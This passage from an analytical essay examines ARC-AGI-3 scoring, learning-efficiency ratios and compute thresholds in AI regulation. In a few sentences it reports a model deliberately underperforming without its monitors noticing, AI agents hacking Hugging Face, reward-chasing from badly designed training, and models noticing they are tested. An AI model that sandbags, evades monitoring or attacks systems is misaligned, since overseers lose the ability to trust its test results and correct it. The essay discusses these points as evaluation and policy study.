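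The score therefore registers improvement only over a narrow range. Falling from five times the human move count to matching it takes about 2.3 halvings. If a model's move count halved every three months, its score on a level would go from zero to full marks in seven months, even though its progress was steady. The actual rise was about that fast. Steady progress can't be the whole explanation, because models tend either to misunderstand a game or to play it about as efficiently as people do.

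The Foundation says the cutoff makes a negligible difference to the results. It does make little difference to the scores, since a model that went over the limit would have earned less than 4% for the level, but it removes the part of the trend that could have given early warning.

A similar problem occurs at the top of the scale. Extra credit on a level stops once a model uses about 13% fewer moves than the baseline, and no game can score above 100%. Astra already uses about half as many moves as people. A model that used a tenth as many moves as people would be a much better player, but it could score only slightly higher than Astra.

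Scores also depend on the test set-up. In the standard harness, ARC Prize recorded 62.7% for Astra at maximum reasoning effort, 17.5% at low effort and, oddly, 35.2% with no reasoning. Someone who had tested only the low setting would have missed most of the jump. In July, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* raised the possibility that the low scores were a "fleeting artifact" that would disappear once models had better memory. OpenAI's experiment with memory settings later that month suggested this was partly right.

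### What a move count leaves unknown

Nobody can calculate the terms of Chollet's formula exactly, but comparing a model with a person avoids some of the difficulty. Suppose both learn the same task with the same priors (P = 0.1) and the same generalization difficulty (GD = 0.6). The person needs 0.5 units of experience and the model needs 1.1. Dividing GD by the sum of priors and experience gives the person a score of 0.6/0.6 = 1.0 and the model 0.6/1.2 = 0.5, so by this formula the model is half as intelligent as the person on this task.

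A tester who knows none of these numbers can still count examples. If each example carries about the same amount of information, the tester will find that the model needed 2.2 times as many as the person, and will estimate that the model is 45% as intelligent, which is close to the correct 50%.

The estimate is wrong if the model was trained on similar tasks without the tester's knowledge. If that training raised its P to 0.4 and lowered its GD to 0.3, as in the earlier example, its correct score would be 0.2, but the tester would still estimate 0.45. In this example, hidden training distorts the estimate far more than the uncomputable terms do.

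Greg Kamradt, the Foundation's president, has raised this problem about video games. In a talk summarized by AI Engineer, he said that material about Pokémon was already in the training data, though he granted that a model exploring the game is impressive. The game therefore can't be used to cleanly separate learning from recall.

Some risks don't depend on why a model learns quickly. A model that masters a hacking technique from two examples is equally dangerous whether it is a very good learner or has already seen a thousand similar techniques. The reason is still important for prediction, because efficiency that comes from practice is a poor guide to how quickly the model will learn in fields where it has had none.

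### Who can push the score up or down

A test also loses its novelty once people start building systems to beat it. Faisal reports that 8,466 teams submitted 98,208 entries to the two ARC competitions in 2026. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, using a system that anyone can run offline. That score is higher than Astra's 62.7% in the standard harness, although the contest uses different hidden games and allows specially built software. A government that treated a score of 50% as an alarm would have had to respond to a system designed for one kind of puzzle game.

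The second ARC test provides an even clearer case. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes AlexNot, a program with no neural network that solved 13.33% of the public puzzles, using 30 seconds on an ordinary processor for each. Case and Danger say this is on par with the top three entries of 2025, which ran on the private puzzles, which are harder to target. Few people would worry that AlexNot might go on to learn something dangerous.

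Developers might also want to keep a score low, especially if a high one brought regulation. They could do this by choosing an unhelpful harness or a low reasoning setting. The model itself might also lower its score, since OpenAI's testers found that Astra could underperform on purpose without its monitors noticing.

Aguilera Briones suggests asking who wrote a standard, who profits from it, who certifies the results and who may change it. ARC-AGI-3 does fairly well on the second question because a nonprofit runs it, rather than a company that sells models. But the Foundation also writes the games, certifies the scores and sets the rules. It changed the human baseline within a month of launch. It also announced a $10,000 limit on each verification run, according to TBPN Digest, yet Astra's official runs cost about $17,000 to $50,000. There may be good reasons for these changes, but a signal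 that triggers rules or spending would need a fixed procedure.

### Tests written after the model is finished

In a better test, a company would first give testers a frozen version of its model. Designers would start writing the tasks only after that, so that the model could not have trained on them. They would try the tasks on people, run the model on them once, and then retire them. The next model would get a new batch.

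Designers also need a way to judge whether a task is really new. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a useful test in which its designers ask whether one program could solve two games and still be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If so, the games are probably too similar.

This would be affordable, at least for small games. The Foundation tried 414 candidate games on people and kept 135, about one in three. At that rate, a batch of 20 would require about 61 candidates. Having ten people try each one, at $12.78 per attempt, would cost about $7,800 before bonuses. Designers' wages would add much more, but the total would still be small compared with the cost of training a leading model.

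Keeping the test tasks secret doesn't stop a company from training on thousands of invented tasks of the same kind, so test designers would also have to change the format. One batch might use grid games, the next an imaginary laboratory instrument, and a third an unfamiliar filing system.

Training a small model from scratch on public data is a cheaper way to remove doubts about training data. Vakde did this in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, using about 1,000 puzzles and an hour and a half on one graphics card. The model's 44% is low compared with the scores of leading language models, but Vakde knew exactly what it had trained on. Tests like this can't show how well the leading models learn, but they could reveal a better learning method while it was still small and commercially useless, the stage at which Byrnes expects nobody to notice it.

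### Learning curves

A final score doesn't show how much a system improved. Suppose two models each get 20 attempts at a task. One goes from 60% accuracy to 70%, and the other goes from 10% to 70%. The second model learned far more, but both have the same final score.

Testers can show how efficiently a player learns by plotting skill against experience. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) plotted the level reached against the number of moves for its first three games. On one game, the winning program in the trial contest made nearly 350 moves that achieved nothing before it discovered which objects it could click. Most people explore briefly and then progress quickly. The curves make these two patterns easy to tell apart, even if both players finish the game.

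Epoch AI's EBR-bench also tests learning over repeated attempts, using a complex board game. In July 2026, Epoch AI found that AI systems struggled to learn from experience in the game. Running EBR-bench on the models that mastered ARC-AGI-3 would show whether their learning carries over to a longer and more complicated game.

### A worked example

The most useful single number would be the amount of experience an AI needs to reach a fixed level of skill, divided by the amount a person needs. Suppose testers invent a set of rules for sorting insurance claims and define success as 90% accuracy on new claims. The median person needs 40 examples with the correct answers to reach that level. A company releases three models, six months apart. The numbers are invented, and the last column shows the score the same results would get under ARC-AGI-3's scoring rule.

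| Model | Month | Examples needed | Ratio to people | ARC-style score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 800 | 20 | 0% |
| B | 6 | 320 | 8 | 0% |
| C | 12 | 100 | 2.5 | 16% |

The ratio fell from 20 to 2.5 in 12 months. To find its halving time, divide the elapsed time by the number of halvings:

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{12}{\log_2(20/2.5)} = \frac{12}{3} = 4 \text{ months}$$

At this rate, a model would match people after another 1.3 halvings, or a little over five months. By month 6, the ratio would have shown rapid progress, even though the ARC-style score had been zero both times. The ratio also keeps falling after models overtake people. A fourth model that needed 20 examples would have a ratio of 0.5, but the ARC-style score would already have reached its maximum.

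However, three measurements are too few for a confident forecast. Suppose each ratio could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. If the first was 13.3 and the last 3.75, the halving time would be about 6.6 months and models would match people in about a year. If they were 30 and 1.67, the halving time would be 2.9 months and models would match people in about two months. More tasks and more people in the comparison group would narrow this range.

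The ratio has an advantage over most benchmark scores because halving the number of examples means the same thing anywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing scale of AI capability has steps of equal size, so a one-point gain may be a large improvement on one part of a scale and a small one on another. But the ratio measures how much experience a model saves, so a fall by half doesn't mean that the danger has doubled.

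The result also depends on which people take part. Testers should report how many people and models never reached the target, because no ratio can be calculated for them.

### Skills that last and skills people use

A test of retention would also begin by teaching a skill until the learner reached the target. The learner would then spend a week on unrelated work before trying the task again. Testers would count how many examples it needed to get back to the target. If it needed 100 examples the first time and 30 the second, it would have kept about 70% of the benefit.

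The unrelated work is an essential part of the test for a model because time alone doesn't change its weights. New tasks can displace its notes or, if it trains as it works, overwrite what it learned. Testers should run each model once with its notes and once without them. A model with fixed weights and no notes would need all 100 examples again. If a new model suddenly needed far fewer, that would be good evidence that its developer had made progress on continual learning.

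The tasks should also include professional skills, because puzzle games can't show whether a model would learn a job quickly. Testers could give separate copies of a model 5, 20 or 80 examples of how one laboratory prepares its reports, and have the laboratory's own staff grade the results without knowing who wrote them. Few training sets include private conventions like these. The tests can use harmless skills in place of dangerous ones, so they don't need to teach anyone how to make a weapon.

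Measuring the ratio for several unrelated skills would help to detect false alarms. If it fell sharply for grid games but not for insurance claims or laboratory reports, the most likely explanation would be targeted training. If it fell for all three, a general improvement in learning would be more likely, as would fast gains in skills that nobody had tested.

### ARC Prize's next tests

ARC Prize is exploring how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement. Open-ended innovation is the theme of ARC-AGI-4, and Faisal reports that players will need to create new ideas instead of applying known ones.

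New ideas are hard to score. If a test's designers already know the answer, a model may only be rediscovering it. If they don't, they need a way to recognize a good answer. Mathematics provides one because a computer can verify a proof, but a test built on mathematics would favor a field in which AI has already had enormous practice.

Self-improvement may be easier to measure. Testers could let a model change its own training method, then see how many examples the resulting model needs to learn a new skill. Repeating this several times would show whether each version learned better than the one before and whether the gains were growing or shrinking. However, a clearly positive result would mean that self-improvement had already begun, so the test might usually detect the danger too late to give advance warning.

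Replacing benchmarks also interrupts the record of learning efficiency. Epoch AI says benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, and ARC-AGI-3 saturated in about six months. If the Foundation moves to ARC-AGI-4 and stops running the old games, nobody will be able to tell whether models are still becoming more efficient at them. The Foundation could continue the record cheaply by running each new model on some of the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games and publishing the move ratios without a cap.

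## What would monitoring look like if it tracked learning?

Comparing how many examples an AI and a person need to learn a task gives useful warning only if someone has agreed in advance to act on the result. As of December 2026, laws and company policies mostly depend instead on how much computation a developer used to train a model and which dangerous skills the model has shown in tests.

### What regulators and companies watch now

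The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models that it classes as a "systemic risk". Article 51 presumes that a model is capable enough to qualify once its training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original training. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10²⁶.

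Lawmakers chose training compute as a stand-in for what a model can do. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act says thresholds "should be strong predictors of generality", and of capabilities and risk, so a threshold that stops predicting them no longer meets the act's own standard.

Companies test for dangerous skills. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers name in advance the capabilities they would consider intolerable without enough safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training make and use biological weapons. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement. Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy had thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and for automating AI research. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covered all of these areas and harmful manipulation.

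None of those 2025 texts set a threshold for learning efficiency. Their thresholds for AI research came closest, but they concern how much a model speeds up a company's research, which it could do with skills gained from enormous amounts of practice.

The EU act does mention learning. The European Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk even if its training compute is below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the act's scientific panel. Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider, and point (e) includes a model's "adaptability to learn new, distinct tasks" along with its autonomy and access to tools. The Commission's guidance says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive in a designation, so adaptability presumably could be too.

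The Commission does not appear to have designated any model on this ground by early December 2026. Annex XIII gives no unit or test for adaptability, so officials would have to choose one before they could rely on adaptability.

### How better learning weakens a compute threshold

Training a model takes roughly six operations per weight per token. A model with 500 billion weights that reads 40 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above both California's threshold and Europe's. A better learner of the same size that needed only a tenth of the text would take 1.2 × 10²⁵, far below California's threshold and barely above Europe's. One that needed only a hundredth would fall below both and might be just as capable.

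Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A compute threshold at that level misses these models whatever the reason for the low figure. Better learning may not be the main reason, since better training data and methods that need less compute would also lower it. The figure is therefore evidence of compute efficiency, but not necessarily of sample efficiency.

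机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the disclosure, adds a forecast from Kaplan. As AI makes research more productive, a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in one training run, even if it did nothing to slow its own research. The size of a single run has become a poor guide to the result, but Kaplan still considers computing perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments and synthetic data use so much of it.

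Some proposed international agreements would let researchers publish better training methods, on the assumption that inspectors could watch every computer cluster large enough to exploit them. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum user worried, based on the figures, that if a frontier model needs much less computing than previously thought, smaller clusters that nobody watches might soon be enough to train one.

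Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic had said "most", which is consistent with its largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10²⁶. Nesov guessed that Fable 5 might have taken 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that methods found since might cut this to a third, in which case matching it would still take 10²⁶ operations. These are an outsider's guesses, but Nesov is right that the important number is how much computing the dangerous capabilities require, which Anthropic's statement doesn't include.

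The gap in SB 53 is also narrowed because a developer that has trained one model above the threshold remains subject to the law as a company. But the law requires a published report at release only for models above the threshold, so a developer can release a very capable model below the threshold without one.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for the threshold to be lowered to 10²⁵ operations, according to 机器之心. That would help for a while, but if the computing needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in about 15 months. If it falls threefold a year, the same drop will take about 25 months. After that, lawmakers would have to lower the threshold again, and each reduction would bring in more developers whose models are harmless.

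Regulators could instead watch how a company divides all its computing. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes regular disclosures, checked by an independent auditor. Its example company spends 64% of its computing on research into more capable models and 19% on serving customers. Larsen and Dean's rough estimate is that capping the research share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. This approach covers the experiments that a limit on single runs leaves out. But a fixed share of computing produces more progress each year as methods improve, and the disclosures wouldn't show whether the models were becoming better learners.

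### Why a skill test goes out of date

A test of dangerous skills measures what a model can do on the day of the test. The US government's review of new models before release is voluntary, and the European Commission's evaluation powers begin only once a model is on the market (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). A single check at either point would be inadequate for a model that kept learning afterward.

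The problem is still fairly small because today's models keep the same weights after release, but customers can add software that helps a model learn. Astra, for example, did much better on ARC-AGI-3 with its developer's memory features than in the plain harness. A company that tested the model only in the plain harness would know little about what the model could learn with those features.

If models begin to learn permanently in use, their owners will need to repeat the tests, and learning efficiency determines how often. Suppose a system needs E relevant examples to acquire a dangerous skill, receives r of them a day, and its owner needs R days to respond. In the worst case, it starts learning just after a test. The gap between tests, T, must then satisfy:

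$$T \le \frac{E}{r} - R$$

With 30 days to respond, and assuming that a test can detect a half-learned skill, the formula gives these invented cases.

| Examples needed | Examples received per day | Time to learn | Longest gap between tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 400 days | 370 days |
| 40 | 1 | 40 days | 10 days |
| 400 | 10 | 40 days | 10 days |
| 40 | 10 | 4 days | No gap is short enough |

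Making a system learn ten times as efficiently has the same effect as letting it pool ten times as much experience from its copies. Evaluators would therefore need to know how efficiently the system learned, how widely the company had deployed it, and what its copies shared. If the system could learn too quickly for any testing schedule to give enough warning, the company would need safeguards in place before the system encountered the relevant examples.

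Safety margins have the same problem. Suppose a company adds safeguards once a model succeeds at a dangerous task half the time, and a new model succeeds 30% of the time, leaving a margin of 20 points. The model would close that gap in 40 attempts if practice improved it by half a point per attempt, but in only seven if practice improved it by three points per attempt. To account for this, companies could state the margin in attempts or examples and require the same number for every model. A model that learns faster would then have to score lower on the test to be released without the safeguards.

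### What evaluators would add

The most direct change would be to teach a model before testing it. The Frontier Model Forum describes a test in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without, and testers compare their success rates. Testers could add a third group, whose model had already worked with several earlier novices and kept notes on what went wrong. If that group did much better than the one with a fresh model, the ordinary test would have understated the danger.

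Companies would also report how fast their unreleased models learn. According to 机器之心, Anthropic had three unreleased models between August and November 2026, and the latest scored 186.3 on the company's version of Epoch's capability index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best public model. Kaplan confirmed that Anthropic was already using its strongest model internally. If that model had also been a much better learner, outsiders testing Fable 5.2 could not have found out.

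California's SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. These summaries could include learning curves. Anthropic also publishes figures on its own research in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of the work AI does, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing. A figure for learning efficiency would fit with these. Davidson has asked AI companies to publish data on their algorithmic progress, which would help outsiders judge how much of any improvement came from better methods.

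Finally, companies and governments would agree on a threshold in advance. They could, for example, agree to act when a model needs no more than four times as many examples as the median person on at least three of five unrelated kinds of task. In the invented insurance example from the last section, the ratio of the model's examples to the person's halved every four months. At that rate, it would fall to four during the tenth month and to one about eight months later.

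In that example, though, testers saw only released models, and the next one came out in month 12. By the time they discovered that the ratio had passed four, they would have had about five months left instead of eight. Testing internal models as they finished training could recover most of the lost time.

A developer that crossed the threshold would face closer scrutiny, not a ban. It would have to repeat its tests for dangerous skills with teaching included, test more often, and let outside evaluators examine its internal models. It might also have to keep memory features switched off until it had finished. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants companies to wait a number of days after training a new frontier model before using it for research into more capable AI. Evaluators could run learning tests during that wait.

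Such a trigger has some precedent. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for a full assessment when a model's effective compute had risen fourfold, or when six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods had accumulated. Effective compute adjusts for better algorithms, so it rises when training becomes more efficient even if the number of operations stays the same. Anthropic has since also tracked a trend in skills. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of notes on the method, the company introduced the index into its safety evaluations with Claude Mythos Preview.

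An agreed threshold would also clarify Chollet's vague statement that people would make progress on handling AGI once they started having it, and it could prompt action before anyone was hurt. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI later asked the state to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

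Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe the dilemma behind SB 53. Lawmakers may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave society exposed if they wait. The law addresses this by making companies produce more evidence, which government bodies can then check. A learning threshold suits this approach because at first it only requires more evidence. If the threshold raised a false alarm, the developer would lose some weeks of work.

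### Who could run the tests

Outside evaluators gained much better access to the leading AI companies in autumn 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR was receiving employee-like access, and that SecureBio and Accenture were also working as evaluators. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as organizations that would work inside the company. Evaluators with this kind of access could test unreleased models and ask what those models had trained on, which is the hardest thing for an outsider to find out.

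Evaluators may also face limits on what they can publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that confidential details might help its competitors move faster. METR could still share its broadest conclusions about risk and say where they depended on redacted material.

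A company would probably object even more strongly to publishing learning curves, because competitors could infer from an unusually steep one that it had found a better method. The evaluators could instead publish only the ratio of the model's learning efficiency to that of human learners, or only whether the model had crossed the agreed threshold. Readers couldn't then check the evaluators' work, so it would help if two organizations ran the tests independently.

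Governments could also do some of this monitoring. The EU's scientific panel, which first met in person on November 23, can alert the Commission to a model below the compute threshold. A learning test run the same way on every model would give the panel a definite result to cite under Annex XIII. The AI Office has also asked for expert advice on evaluators working inside companies, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*. In the United States, California seems the most likely state to introduce a legal requirement. In November, the Governor of California's office (2026) announced its next steps toward mandatory safety standards and oversight.

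### Objections

Skill tests detect danger more directly than learning tests do. A model that can break into a bank is dangerous no matter how many examples it needed to learn how. OpenAI's tests showed that Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold for hacking, and the company blocked the model's most advanced hacking abilities before release. Low ARC-AGI-3 scores were falsely reassuring about hacking in the first half of 2026. I don't see a good answer to this objection if anyone proposes to replace skill tests with learning tests.

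Learning tests are easier to defend as an addition to skill tests than as a replacement. A skill test covers only the skills that someone thought to include, and the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). A learning test can't predict which new skill will appear, but evaluators can use it to estimate how soon their list of skills and their latest results will be out of date.

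Inefficient learners can also be dangerous, as the hacking incidents of July showed. The threshold should therefore add scrutiny for models that learn quickly but never reduce it for models that learn slowly. Otherwise, a developer could use a poor learning score to argue for less scrutiny, which would repeat the skeptical argument's mistake in regulation.

A more serious difficulty is that developers could game the measure. Kaplan has raised this concern about a proposal from OpenAI's Pachocki, who suggested that companies adopt common limits, defined partly by pretraining loss, and not cross each one until they could monitor their models well enough. As 机器之心 explains, a developer could make its loss look worse by changing the last stage of pretraining or the training objective. This would do it little commercial harm, because customers don't pay for low loss. To make a model look worse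 on a broad index of capability, the developer would have to either sell a worse product or lie about it.

Puzzle games have the same weakness as loss. Customers don't buy models to solve puzzles, so a company that wanted to stay under a learning threshold could let its model do badly at them without losing sales. It would be more reluctant to sell a model that took weeks to learn a customer's filing rules, so learning tests should use the kinds of work that customers pay for. Companies would then have a reason to train heavily on such work, which could make a model look like a better learner than it is, but under a one-way rule this would only bring the model more scrutiny.

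Kaplan also warns that limiting one part of training pushes effort into the others. If companies capped pretraining, they might use much heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, where one badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. Anthropic measured misaligned behavior in four recent models that went through later training at the same time. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, which is worse than the 2.67 scored by the largest, Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this result preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was the most likely to notice that it was in a test. A hard cap on learning efficiency might do similar harm by rewarding companies that built skills through large amounts of practice. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Anthropic would rather combine several measures, including a finished model's capabilities, its ability to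 escape monitoring, and how much AI contributes to building new systems.

A threshold could also discourage useful research. Better learners would be most valuable where data are scarce, as with rare diseases or languages that few people write. A rule that flagged every improvement in learning would most burden university groups, which have little computing power and often study how to learn more efficiently.

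Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, face a similar choice about which work should count toward a limit on AI research. They would rather include some harmless work than miss work that speeds AI up, and they treat activities that use very little computing as negligible. That exemption would protect most small groups. It is less safe for research on learning, because someone can test a new learning method with very little computing, as Vakde did on the ARC puzzles for 67 cents.

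Applying the threshold only to finished models from large developers would exempt small experiments. But it would also miss the case Byrnes fears most, in which a little-known team finds a much better learning method that needs only modest computing power. Compute thresholds would miss that team too, as would evaluators who work inside Anthropic and OpenAI.
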